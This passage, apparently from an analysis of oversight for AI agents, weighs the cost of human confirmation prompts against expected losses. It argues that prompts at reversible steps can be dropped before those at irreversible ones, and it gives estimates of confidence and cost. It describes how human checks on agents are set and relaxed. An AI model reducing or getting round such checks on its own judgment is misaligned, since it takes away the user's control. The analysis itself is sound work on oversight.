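The cost comparison supports this, but suggests that the user should drop the prompts at reversible steps much sooner than those at irreversible steps. An agent has to complete about 150 jobs without a harmful step before a user can be 95 percent confident that q is below 2 percent. Even if q were 0.2 percent, the two prompts at irreversible steps would cost $1 and prevent $60 of expected loss from a $50,000 mistake, assuming the same 60 percent detection rate.
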